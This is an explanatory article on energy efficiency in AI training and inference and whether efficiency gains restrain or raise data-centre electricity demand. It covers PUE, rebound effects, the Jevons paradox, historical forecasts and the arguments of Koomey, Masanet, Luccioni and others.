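# Energy efficiency in AI training and inference and its effect on total power demand

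## How AI uses electricity, and when efficiency saves it

Energy efficiency in artificial intelligence (AI) is how much useful computing AI systems do per unit of electricity. It has improved very quickly through better chips, training methods that need less computing, and the reuse of earlier computation. The electricity use of data centres, the buildings full of servers where most of this computing happens, has still risen. There are three main accounts of how efficiency affects this demand. The first is that efficiency keeps demand well below what it would otherwise be. The second is that efficiency makes AI cheaper, which increases its use so much that electricity demand rises. The third is that efficiency has little effect on total demand, at least for some years, because the supply of chips, sites and money determines how much electricity AI can use.

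### Training, inference and the chips behind them

Most of the recent growth in AI's electricity use comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by running large amounts of data through the model, both before a release and between releases. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a recent training run for a leading model took about 10^26 calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

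Inference happens after training, when someone uses the model. The model processes the request and generates its reply in tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. A chatbot reply takes about 100 trillion calculations, a trillionth as many as the training run.

Training and inference consist mostly of simple arithmetic that a machine can do in parallel, so AI companies run them on accelerators, chips built for that purpose. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

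A watt measures power, the rate at which a device draws energy. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a device uses when it draws one watt for one hour. A newer AI chip can draw more power than an older one yet use less energy for the same work. A chart by the bank MUFG (2026) lists power ratings of 700 watts for Nvidia's H100 chip and 1,400 watts for the newer B300. Suppose, for illustration, that the B300 does four times as much work per hour. It would then use half as much energy for each piece of work, despite drawing twice the power. Engineers express this efficiency as performance per watt, the computing work done per second for each watt. Since a watt is one joule per second, this equals the work done per joule.

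Figures for whole data centres use larger units. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh, roughly as much as 500 billion of those replies, according to an estimate cited in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The final training run accounts for only part of the electricity used to develop a new model, because developers use much more computing on experiments and on models they never release. Even so, Our World in Data thinks inference probably now uses more electricity than training, though companies publish too little about training for anyone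 to be certain.

### What the building adds

GPUs account for less than half of the power that an AI data centre draws. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated the breakdown from the specifications of a site running Nvidia's GB200 systems at full load. For every watt that goes to the GPUs, the rest of the server takes about 0.53 watts and other computing equipment, such as network switches, about 0.21. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take another 0.70, bringing the total to 2.44 watts.

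Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the last of those items. It is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. According to IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness*, the theoretical minimum is 1.0, at which cooling and everything else outside the computing equipment would use no electricity. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 in its yearly survey of operators, while large new sites routinely achieve 1.3 or lower.

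A quoted PUE may describe peak load or a whole year. Epoch AI uses 1.4 for an AI site at peak load, which bears on the size of the grid connection, and 1.14 for a year's electricity bill. PUE also doesn't measure how efficiently the computing equipment uses its electricity, so it can get worse when the servers use less. If the servers' consumption falls from 100 units to 50 while cooling stays at 20, PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.4, even though the site's total consumption falls from 120 units to 70.

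### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in its April 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. Consumption at AI-focused data centres, which are designed around accelerators, grew by 50 percent. Using 485 TWh in a year is an average load of about 55 GW.

Our World in Data, using IEA data, puts electricity use at 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres and 330 TWh for all others, together about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. The growth rates imply that AI-focused sites added about 52 TWh during 2025 and all data centres together about 70 TWh, so roughly three quarters of the increase came from sites that use about a third of the sector's electricity. The line between the two groups is blurry, however, so the 155 TWh figure is more a proxy for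 AI's electricity use than a measurement of it.

Other estimates of the total differ considerably. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates 447 TWh for 2025 and forecasts 565 TWh for 2026. S&P Global's figure for 2025, published by the Energy Institute, is 788 TWh. Our World in Data attributes most of the gap between S&P's and the IEA's figures to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes and the IEA excludes. The rest probably comes from S&P's method, which starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily the equipment is used. Both series rise between 2020 and 2025, the IEA's by about 80 percent and S&P's by about 90 percent.

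### Total energy as a product

The electricity that AI uses is the product of four numbers:

Total energy = number of tasks × tokens per task × energy per token × PUE

Energy per token here covers only the computing equipment, and PUE adds the energy used by the rest of the building. With made-up but plausible inputs of a billion requests a day, 500 tokens per request, 0.001 Wh per token and a PUE of 1.2, each request would use 0.6 Wh and the yearly total would be 0.22 TWh. That is less than a two-thousandth of what data centres used in 2025. The IEA similarly estimates that simple AI text queries would need less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional internet search. Short chats therefore cannot explain data centres' total electricity use. The same multiplication covers training if a training run is counted as one very large task and the text it reads as its tokens.

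Each kind of efficiency acts on a particular factor. Better accelerators lower the energy per token, because doubling performance per watt halves the electricity each calculation uses. Algorithmic efficiency reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of model performance. In inference, it mostly lowers energy per token, because a smaller model that matches an older, larger one does fewer calculations for every token. In training, it can also cut the number of tokens a run has to read. Caching stores the intermediate results for text the model has already read, so the system does not have to process those tokens again. They still count towards the task, so the average energy per token drops. A model that reaches its answer in fewer words reduces tokens per task. Better cooling and power supply reduce PUE.

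Savings on different factors compound because the factors multiply. If energy per token is halved and PUE falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the same tasks need 40 percent of the original electricity. But PUE cannot fall below 1, so a site already at 1.14 could save at most 12 percent by eliminating all its overhead. Any larger saving has to come from the computing itself.

Growth in AI's electricity use has to come from more tasks and more tokens per task, and no engineering improvement acts directly on the number of tasks. The IEA says that energy use per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year. If that held for everything an AI-focused site does, a 50 percent rise in electricity use over a year would imply about fifteen times as much work, counted in tasks like those of a year earlier. The true multiple is surely different, since these sites also train models and keep older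 chips running. Still, the IEA reports that active users at the major providers only tripled over the past year, so user growth alone would not explain most of such an increase.

### Rebound and backfire

The factors in the product are not independent, because making a task cheaper gives people a reason to run more tasks, or more demanding ones.

The rebound effect is the part of an expected energy saving that is lost because greater efficiency leads to more use. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) illustrates it with an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours. If the owner runs it more because each hour costs less, and this uses 1 of the 10 kilowatt-hours saved, the rebound is 10 percent. A rebound above 100 percent means that the efficiency gain has raised total energy use.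 This is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who described it for coal in the 1860s.

Some of the extra energy use may come from products other than the one that improved. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, distinguish the direct effect, in which people use the improved service more, from an indirect one, in which they spend the money they saved on something else that takes energy, such as a holiday flight. Lower prices can also affect the wider economy. The condition below covers only the direct effect.

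Whether efficiency saves electricity depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use caused by a one percent fall in price, other things equal. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) defines demand as elastic if a discount of some percentage raises the quantity bought by more than that percentage. Let η (eta) be the elasticity and s the share of a task's cost that the efficiency improvement reduces. Assume that sellers pass the whole saving on in their prices.

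Now let efficiency rise by one percent. The affected part of the cost falls by one percent, so the price of a task falls by s percent. Use then rises by η times s percent. Each task, meanwhile, needs one percent less energy. Energy use is tasks multiplied by energy per task, and for small changes the percentages simply add:

Percentage change in energy use = (ηs − 1) × percentage rise in efficiency

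The rebound is therefore ηs, where η is the elasticity of demand and s is the share of the cost that the improvement reduces. Backfire requires ηs to exceed 1. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell derive the general form of this result, in which the response of energy use to efficiency equals the response of demand minus one. When the improvement reduces the entire cost, s is 1 and backfire requires only that η exceed 1. When it reduces a tenth of the cost, η must exceed 10.

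Hull and Sattath consider a case in which electricity is the only cost. Cryptocurrency miners give up their throwaway calculations and earn the same rewards by doing useful matrix multiplication, the kind of arithmetic that AI uses. The rewards subsidize the useful work, which lowers its price. If demand has an elasticity of 3 at the starting price, and the rewards equal a quarter of what users already spend on the useful work, the price drops by a sixth and demand rises by half. Total electricity use rises by 20 percent, even though the wasteful mining has stopped.

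### A worked example

This example assumes that elasticity is 2 at every price and that efficiency doubles. These inputs are illustrative, as is the electricity share of one tenth in the first column.

| | Only electricity is saved, a tenth of cost | The whole cost of a task halves |
|---|---|---|
| Price | falls 5 percent | falls 50 percent |
| Use | rises about 11 percent | quadruples |
| Energy per task | halves | halves |
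| Total energy | falls to about 55 percent | doubles |
| Rebound | about 11 percent | 300 percent |

People respond to price in exactly the same way in both columns, and the engineering gain per task is identical. The whole difference lies in how much of the cost the improvement reaches. (For small changes the formula gives a rebound of 20 percent in the first column. A doubling yields less because electricity makes up a shrinking share of the cost as the saving proceeds.)

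Electricity's share of the cost may be less than a tenth. Epoch AI has modelled the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States at $8.5 billion a year. At the model's 71 percent utilisation, PUE of 1.14 and price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $590 million a year, or about 7 percent of the total. An improvement that saved only electricity would then backfire only if the elasticity were above 14.

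Many improvements save more than electricity. If a new algorithm halves the calculations behind each answer, the same chips can serve twice as many answers, which halves both the hardware cost and the electricity per answer. That improvement belongs in the right-hand column, while better cooling belongs in the left. A new accelerator could fall anywhere between the two, depending on its price. If it does twice the work per watt but costs as much per calculation as its predecessor, the buyer saves only on electricity. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell argue that rebound estimates are often too high because they ignore the extra cost of efficient equipment. But they single out computing as a field where efficiency has long come with falling capital costs, which increases the rebound.

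A user's costs may also include much more than the AI company's price. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using AI to evaluate work, argues that the relevant quantity is the total cost of a usable result, including integration and human review. Suppose a firm pays one dollar for an AI task and nine dollars for an employee to check it. Halving the AI price then cuts the full cost by only 5 percent. If the elasticity of 2 applies to that full cost, the result is again the one in the left-hand column, however much the provider itself saved. The rebound also shrinks if the seller keeps part of the saving as profit. In the small-change formula, keeping half the saving halves the rebound.

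### Why rising totals do not settle the cause

AI's efficiency and energy use have both risen. The efficiency gains may have caused the increase in energy use, an outcome called backfire, but the two rising together does not prove it. The rebound effect compares actual energy use with what it would have been without the efficiency gain, which nobody observes. Gillingham and colleagues stress that a pure estimate has to isolate the response to efficiency while holding the product's other attributes constant. This is difficult for AI because the same research often makes a model both cheaper and more capable, and customers who start using it because it can now do the job are not responding to its price.

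Growth in electricity use does not by itself show whether efficiency restrained that growth or caused it. Suppose that in one year efficiency doubles and the use of AI triples, so electricity use rises by half, the same growth that the IEA reports for AI-focused sites in 2025. In one hypothetical case, use would have tripled at any price because the models got better. The rebound is then zero, and without the efficiency gain electricity use would have tripled too. In a second case, use would have stayed flat at the old price, and it tripled only because the cost of a task halved and demand had an elasticity of about 1.6. The rebound is then 200 percent, and efficiency caused the entire increase.

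## The case that efficiency keeps power demand in check

Some of the strongest doubts about forecasts of soaring demand come from researchers who have spent decades measuring how much electricity data centres use. The best known are Jonathan Koomey, an independent analyst, Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Arman Shehabi of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They accept that electricity use is rising now, but argue that efficiency gains have offset most of the growth in computing before, and that forecasts which leave out those gains turn out far too high.

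In the talk *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, Koomey (2026) argues that people often underestimate how fast computing per kilowatt-hour can grow, especially after the first rush into a new technology.

### The plateau of 2010 to 2018

In 2018 the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much work as in 2010 but used only about 6 percent more electricity. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues published this result in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (*Science*, 2020) to correct widely cited claims that data centres' energy use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next.

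No official worldwide statistics existed, so the team built its total from the equipment up. Masanet and Lei (2020) explain this bottom-up method in *How much energy do data centers really use?* Researchers estimate the electricity used by the servers, storage drives and network devices installed in each type of data centre, then add cooling and other overhead. The common alternative is to scale up an old estimate in line with internet traffic or investment. Bottom-up models capture efficiency gains that this kind of extrapolation misses, but they need a lot of data and time, so such studies are infrequent.

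*Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) reports that data center electricity use rose from 194 to 205 TWh, while electricity use per compute instance fell by about 20 percent a year. Compute instances, the article's measure of work, are roughly the separate applications or virtual machines running on the world's servers.

One cause was virtualisation, software that lets a single server run many applications at once. The number of physical servers grew by only 30 percent, so the average server carried five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010. This saves electricity because a server draws considerable power even when idle. In a made-up example, a server draws 200 watts when idle and 400 when fully busy. Five such servers running at 10 percent of capacity draw 1,100 watts in total, while one doing the same work at 50 percent draws 300.

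Equipment also became more efficient. Servers in 2018 used about a quarter as much electricity per computation as those in 2010, and storage drives used almost a tenth as much per terabyte. The storage gain mattered because installed storage capacity grew 26-fold.

Cooling and power supply also became more efficient, and PUE fell by 25 percent. If total electricity use rose by 6 percent over the same period, the computing equipment must have used about 40 percent more electricity in 2018 than in 2010. Without the lower PUE, total use would have grown moderately instead of reaching a plateau.

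The remaining cause was a move from server rooms run by individual companies to very large "hyperscale" sites, many of them run by cloud providers. Nearly all the growth in US server shipments after 2010 went to hyperscale sites, as Koomey notes in *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years*. Hyperscale operators keep servers busier, so they need fewer for the same services. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) credit this move with enabling much of the improvement in cooling and server use. Its savings therefore overlap with those from the other causes and shouldn't be added to them.

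At 2010 efficiency, the computing done in 2018 would have needed about 1,260 TWh of electricity. But companies would not have bought so much computing at 2010 costs, so the true saving was smaller than this figure implies. The rebound could have been anywhere from zero, if computing would have grown just as fast without the efficiency gains, to about 107 percent, if cheaper computing caused all of the growth.

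Researchers also disagree about total data center energy use. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* cites estimates for 2020 of 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Borderstep, a German group. Mytton helped review 258 published estimates and judged these two groups' global models the only credible ones.

### Growth returns in the United States

Lawrence Berkeley researchers have made bottom-up estimates of US data center energy use since 2007. The table combines figures from Shehabi and colleagues with those in the laboratory's latest report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026).

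| Year | US data centre electricity use | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 61 TWh | 1.5 percent |
| 2014 | 58 TWh | about 1.5 percent |
| 2018 | 76 TWh | 1.9 percent |
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4 percent |
| 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7 percent |
| 2030 (projected) | 649 TWh | 11.8 percent |

Electricity use was flat at about 60 TWh from 2014 to 2016, then grew by 18 percent a year between 2018 and 2023. Growth resumed in 2017, about five years before ChatGPT came out. According to Shehabi and colleagues, that was when servers with GPUs for AI became numerous enough to affect the total, though conventional servers also used more electricity. In the IEA's data, global growth also sped up in 2017, to about 12 percent a year. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) attributes the global increase to cloud computing, online media and social media as well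 as AI.

The 2026 report puts growth in 2024 at 14 percent, after a small downward revision to the figure for 2023. Smith and colleagues expect growth of 22 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in 2026. Newer chips do more computing per unit of energy, they write, but the growth in demand "more than offset these efficiency gains". The report, which Shehabi co-wrote, comes from the same group that documented the earlier plateau, and it shows that the plateau has ended. Efficiency is no longer keeping data centres' electricity use flat, but proponents of this view can still argue that it holds use well below what the growth in computing would otherwise require, and that it may catch up again.

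### Forecasts that failed

In 1999 *Forbes* published an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". People claimed at the time that the internet used 8 percent of US electricity and all computers 13 percent, and that the computers' share would reach 50 percent within 10 to 20 years. Koomey gives the correct figures as 1 percent for the internet and 3 percent for all computers. Another claim, that a wireless PalmPilot (a handheld organiser) used as much electricity as a refrigerator when the network behind it was included, was too high by a factor of 2,000.

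These early estimates were wrong about electricity use at the time, while later ones went wrong mainly by extrapolating. An analyst in 2010 who correctly foresaw that data centre traffic would grow elevenfold by 2018, but assumed that electricity per unit of traffic would fall by 15 percent a year, would have forecast a tripling of electricity use. The actual fall was about 25 percent a year, and those ten extra percentage points were enough to cancel almost all of the growth.

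Simple arithmetic would have caught some of the errors. One popular claim was that watching half an hour of Netflix emitted as much carbon dioxide as driving almost four miles. Masanet and Lei point out that, for this to be true, the data centres serving Netflix would have had to use about 370 TWh a year, or 1.8 times their estimate for all the world's data centres combined. Another claim was that data centres emitted as much carbon dioxide as aviation. That would have required their electricity to produce more than four times as much carbon dioxide per unit as power from an average coal plant.

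Electric utilities have also tended to forecast too high. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a report funded by Nvidia, collected the forecasts of 14 utilities and grid operators that cover about three quarters of US generation. From 2009 to 2023, the forecasts were usually higher than actual demand. Developers often approach several utilities about the same data centre, and each utility may count it. Koomey adds that utilities earn money on new investment and fear blackouts more than unused capacity, while technology companies want to be sure of having power if they decide to build. London Economics International (2025) likewise found an inherent bias in these forecasts, and Canary Media reports that the consultancy Grid Strategies thinks utilities may be overstating data centre demand by as much as 40 percent. Double counting is a good reason to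 distrust utilities' forecasts, but it isn't evidence that better chips or software will hold demand down.

The sceptics have also been wrong. In 2016 Shehabi, Koomey, Masanet and others projected that US data centres' electricity use would stay flat through 2020 on current trends, and would fall if operators did more to save energy. Actual use from 2018 to 2020 was above all their scenarios because, as Shehabi and colleagues now write, the scenarios did not capture the rise of AI. More recently, installed US capacity for 2025 came out 16 percent above the forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF, according to Utility Dive. Forecasters today could overestimate demand by missing efficiency gains, as those who raised the old alarms did, or underestimate it by missing a new use for computers, as Shehabi and colleagues did in 2016.

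Koomey, Masanet and Lei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, were cautious about the future. Koomey wrote that known efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of demand after 2018, which would take about three years at the pace of the previous eight. Masanet and Lei warned that demand from AI in particular might begin to grow faster than efficiency improves during the 2020s.

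### Can it happen again?

The most serious objection is that the savings of the 2010s came from eliminating waste that AI companies never had, since they start in hyperscale sites. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the biggest source of savings in that decade was the move out of inefficient company server rooms, and that operators have already made that move.

The estimates for cooling support this. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for US sites serving AI equipment in 2024, and expect 1.136 in 2030. That improvement would save less than 1 percent of those sites' electricity over six years, whereas the fall in PUE between 2010 and 2018 saved a quarter.

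Proponents reply that most of the remaining savings lie in the computing itself. Mytton lists better accelerators, model designs and scheduling, and the use of smaller models for more of the work. Koomey adds smaller training datasets, arithmetic with fewer digits, and running models on users' own devices. The IEA's finding that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year suggests that such savings are large and already under way.

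As evidence for gains from software, Koomey and colleagues cite a study by Charles Leiserson and others in which better programming and better use of the hardware sped up a matrix multiplication about 60,000 times. That study started from a simple Python program. AI companies already run heavily tuned code for this operation, so they have already made most of that gain. Their remaining savings come more from doing less arithmetic, for example by sending easy requests to a small model.

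Reducing idle time could also save electricity, much as it could in the server rooms of 2010. Companies size their inference systems for the busiest hours, so Smith and colleagues assume that AI inference servers will use an average of only 20 percent of their computing capacity in 2030, and that an idle server draws 20 percent of its rated power. Even if a busy server draws its full rated power, idling would then account for about 44 percent of an inference server's electricity use. Raising utilisation to 60 percent would cut the electricity used per unit of work by more than a third.

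But that reduces the total only if companies respond by buying fewer chips. Smith and colleagues also model a case with the same number of servers, in which inference utilisation and idle power are both 30 percent. In that case, total use in 2030 is 21 percent higher than in their main projection.

Koomey and colleagues reject the Jevons paradox argument that greater efficiency must increase total energy use. They say energy is only one of the costs of computing, and people adopt a new technology because its benefits exceed all of its costs. In *Understanding AI Energy Use* (2026), Koomey and Masanet apply this reasoning to the present boom. They argue that demand for AI is growing faster than efficiency because a new technology is spreading quickly, for reasons other than energy efficiency.

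This argument is persuasive for improvements that save only electricity, but much weaker for software improvements and smaller models, which also save on chips. The improvements that best address Mytton's objection are therefore also the most likely to increase use. Shehabi and colleagues say that customers' response to price still needs research.

### What the view predicts

Koomey expects impressive growth in AI's electricity use in the near term and says nobody knows what will happen after that. Data centres' electricity use has grown quickly before, roughly doubling from 2000 to 2005. The industry then focused on efficiency, growth slowed until 2010, and use stayed nearly flat until 2018. Koomey and Masanet see the same pattern in the early AI boom, when companies bought whatever hardware they could get and began to care about efficiency only when they ran into constraints. But developers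 have often used efficiency gains to train bigger models, and Koomey and Masanet say future gains may not outpace demand.

This view implies that actual electricity use for the rest of the decade will be near the low end of current forecasts. Koomey thinks the conventional forecasts are probably near the top of the plausible range, because they assume that building ever larger models will remain worthwhile. He wants planners to consider scenarios in which AI's electricity use eventually declines. The IEA explores a milder possibility in its High Efficiency Case. Mytton also doubts the most extreme projections, reasoning that the incentive to cut costs will eventually limit electricity use, but still expects US data centres to use 400 to 600 TWh a year around 2030, two to three times the 2024 figure.

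Signs of slower growth in power demand are mixed so far. In January 2026 PJM, the largest US grid operator, cut its demand outlook, but it still expects data centres to drive growth of 17 percent by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. Low electricity use in 2030 would not by itself prove that efficiency had kept demand in check. Smith and colleagues get their lowest projection, 521 TWh, by assuming fewer chips, shorter chip lifetimes and slightly less busy training servers, with no breakthrough in efficiency. The case for efficiency would be stronger if the amount of AI work kept rising while growth in electricity use slowed.

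## The case that efficiency raises total power demand

Some researchers think the Jevons paradox, which comes from a book about coal, fits AI well. They argue that more efficient computing is also cheaper, and that people find so many new uses for it that total electricity demand ends up higher than it would have been without the efficiency gain. Koomey and colleagues reject the paradox as an account of AI's electricity use.

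### Jevons on coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when many people in Britain worried that the country would run out of cheap coal. A common answer was that engineers would learn to use coal more efficiently. There was plenty of room to improve, since a good steam engine got only about a sixth of the possible work out of its fuel. Jevons thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect greater efficiency to reduce coal consumption.

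Jevons starts from a formula much like the one for AI's energy use. The coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. He argues that if blast furnaces need less coal for a given amount of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new investment. The price of iron then falls and people buy more of it. Eventually there are enough additional furnaces that total coal use rises. If it does not rise within that industry, he expects the industry's growth to stimulate others that also burn coal.

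In Scotland, the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its earlier level, while ironmakers' total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. These figures alone don't prove backfire. At the old efficiency, coal use would have risen as fast as iron output, so the efficiency gain raised coal use only if output would have grown less than tenfold without it. That is plausible, because people found many new uses for cheaper iron, but nobody could observe how much output would have grown if iron had stayed expensive.

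Efficiency can also raise fuel use by making a machine affordable for new uses. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so it burned almost no coal. John Smeaton later nearly doubled the efficiency of a better design, which made it profitable. Jevons expected the same to happen with the steam plough, which at the time cost about as much to use as horses. He thought a modest fuel saving would make it cheaper than horses, and farms would start burning coal in their fields for the first time.

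Jevons made an exception for homes, which burned about a third of Britain's coal. He thought most of the coal saved there would stay in the ground for later generations. This matters for the modern debate because much of the best evidence on rebound comes from households.

### From one industry to the whole economy

In the 1980s two economists separately revived the argument. Daniel Khazzoom argued that California's efficiency standards for household appliances ignored rebound. Leonard Brookes, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, argued that greater efficiency would raise energy demand across the whole economy. Harry Saunders named the idea after both in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth* (1992). According to the postulate, if energy prices stay the same, efficiency improvements that pay for themselves always make an economy's energy use higher than it would have been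 without them.

Saunders examined the postulate using neoclassical growth theory, which models a country's output as a function of inputs such as capital, labour and energy. In these models, efficiency can raise energy use by lowering the cost of the work energy does and by speeding up economic growth. Saunders concluded that the theory allows backfire under fairly reasonable conditions, a weaker claim than the postulate that backfire always happens.

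The result depends on how easily companies can use energy in place of other inputs. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Energy Rebound Battle* recounts that Saunders tried several versions of the model and that this mattered most in all of them. A simplified model shows why. Let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch to an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. At zero they always use inputs in the same proportions. For small changes, with a constant energy price:

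Percentage change in energy use = percentage growth in output + (σ − 1) × percentage rise in efficiency

Suppose that energy makes up 5 percent of costs, capital and labour are fixed, and energy efficiency rises by 10 percent. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between energy and the other inputs, is 0.5, output grows by about 0.3 percent and energy use falls by about 4.7 percent. If σ is 1, output and energy use both grow by about 0.5 percent, which is a small backfire. Over a longer period, the extra output also funds more capital, which raises energy use further.

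For AI, much depends on how easily companies can replace their employees' work with computing. If it is easy, they will shift a great deal of that work to computing as computing gets cheaper. Saunders also found that efficiency gains in labour and capital raise energy use. AI that makes workers more productive could therefore increase electricity use in factories and offices, regardless of how much data centres use.

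### The argument applied to AI

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply these ideas to AI. They object to a 2022 prediction by David Patterson and others that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink as chips, models and data centres improved. Luccioni and colleagues accept that efficiency was largely enough to contain computing's environmental impact in the past, but they see no reason to assume AI will follow the same path.

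Their example of the direct rebound effect, in which people use more of the improved product, is the growth in Nvidia's GPU shipments. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient.

Their example of an indirect effect, which works through other products, is consumer electronics. Apple's AI features run only on recent iPhones, so someone who wants them may have to buy a new phone, which takes energy and materials to make. This stretches the usual meaning of "indirect effect", because the buyer hasn't saved any money, and economists normally use the term for people spending their savings on something else.

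Economy-wide rebound includes changes in what an economy produces and consumes. Luccioni and colleagues give the example of an AI system that plans deliveries. It may cut the fuel each van needs, but if it also makes delivery faster, people may order more often and vans may drive further in total. They also point to technology companies' long-term contracts for renewable power, which help finance new wind and solar plants. This example fits less well because the contracts result more from the companies' growth and climate targets than from efficient AI.

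These examples explain how rebound could arise, but they don't measure it. Nvidia might have sold as many chips, or even more, if they had been less efficient. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) claims that total use grows far more rapidly as efficiency per task improves, but it doesn't measure that effect either. The paper benchmarks the energy, water and carbon behind AI models' answers, and such measurements cannot show why people ask for more of them. Wu and colleagues at Meta wrote in 2022 that efficiency gains at the company had led to new uses of AI. That is evidence of some rebound, though not necessarily of one above 100 percent.

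*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives improved efficiency and elastic demand for computing as the conditions for a direct rebound effect. Those are really the conditions for backfire, a rebound large enough to raise total energy use, and only when the improvement lowers the whole cost of a task. A smaller rebound needs only some response to price. The paper adds that hardware efficiency is becoming harder and more expensive to improve. If so, hardware will also cause less rebound in future, and growth in electricity use will need another explanation.

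### DeepSeek and the stock market

The Jevons paradox was widely discussed in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a model that had taken relatively little computing to train. Shares in power companies fell on the news because investors reasoned that cheaper models would need less electricity than they had expected. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked Jevons in response, saying that people would use much more AI if it became more efficient.

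For Nadella, whose company sells AI services, this was good news. The Conversation's *DeepSeek claims to have cured AI's environmental headache* (2025) made the same prediction but presented it as an environmental warning. It cited an estimate that the AI industry would use between 85 and 134 TWh a year by 2027. AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, so even the top of that range was probably too low.

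Electricity use kept rising after R1, but this doesn't show that Nadella's explanation was right. Data centres take years to plan and build, so companies must have committed to much of 2025's growth before they heard of R1.

R1's design also affects how much energy it uses. Luccioni and colleagues note that the model has almost 700 billion parameters, so running it takes several GPUs with a lot of memory. It also writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, which takes more energy than a short reply. R1 therefore uses more energy in inference, although DeepSeek saved energy in training. The extra energy per answer comes from the model's design and would be needed even if lower prices had attracted no new users, so it isn't a rebound in the economic sense.

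### What studies of other technologies have found

Economists have measured rebound for decades, mostly in heating, cooling and driving. Sorrell's 2007 assessment for the UK Energy Research Centre draws on more than 500 studies and reports. In rich countries, the direct rebound for household heating and cooling and for car travel was probably below 30 percent, and perhaps closer to 10 percent for cars, so efficiency gains probably delivered at least 70 percent of the expected savings before any indirect effects.

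Estimates for whole economies are higher and much less certain. Several of the modelling studies in the assessment suggested that rebound might often exceed 50 percent. In *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound*, a Breakthrough Institute interview, Sorrell describes a global model in which the total rebound from a set of efficiency policies was 52 percent, though the modellers had assumed the size of the direct effect and calculated only the rest. The blogger Andy Masley reports in *Jevons' Paradox* that a 2021 review by Paul Brockway and others found a similar median of about 50 to 60 percent, with some cases at 100 percent or more.

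Gillingham and colleagues conclude that existing research gives little support to the idea of backfire. They also urge care with the estimates, because most studies measure how people respond to fuel prices and assume that they respond to efficiency gains in the same way. One study of driving found that people respond less to efficiency than to fuel prices, while another found that they respond more. Studies that compare places with different fuel prices also tend to exaggerate the response, since the places differ in other ways.

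The 2007 assessment likewise found the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate unverified, and judged the evidence for it "indirect, suggestive and ambiguous". The Jevons paradox is therefore almost certainly wrong as a general law of energy use. It may still hold for AI, because language models differ from home heating in several ways that affect rebound.

### Why AI might be different

A family that can afford to keep its house at 21 degrees won't start heating it to 30 when it gets a more efficient boiler. Demand for heating is close to saturation, meaning that people already have about as much as they want. Sorrell expects larger rebounds in developing countries, where people still lack many energy services, and notes that the direct effect alone may sometimes exceed 100 percent there. Demand for AI is probably more like demand for energy in those countries than demand for heating in a house that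 is already warm.

The 2007 assessment also describes backfire as most likely with general-purpose technologies, which are useful in most parts of an economy. Backfire is especially likely when these technologies are at an early stage and when producers adopt them to make other things. The assessment's examples are steam engines in the nineteenth century and electric motors in the early twentieth. AI seems to fit this description, although economists have so far only proposed that large AI models are general-purpose technologies.

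Another reason is that many improvements in AI save chips as well as electricity. Sorrell says that using capital and labour more efficiently amplifies the rebound, and that the economy-wide estimates of around 50 percent leave this out. Gillingham and colleagues say economists have a limited understanding of economy-wide rebound, particularly where efficiency leads to innovation and productivity growth. The evidence is therefore weakest for these effects, which would matter most for AI.

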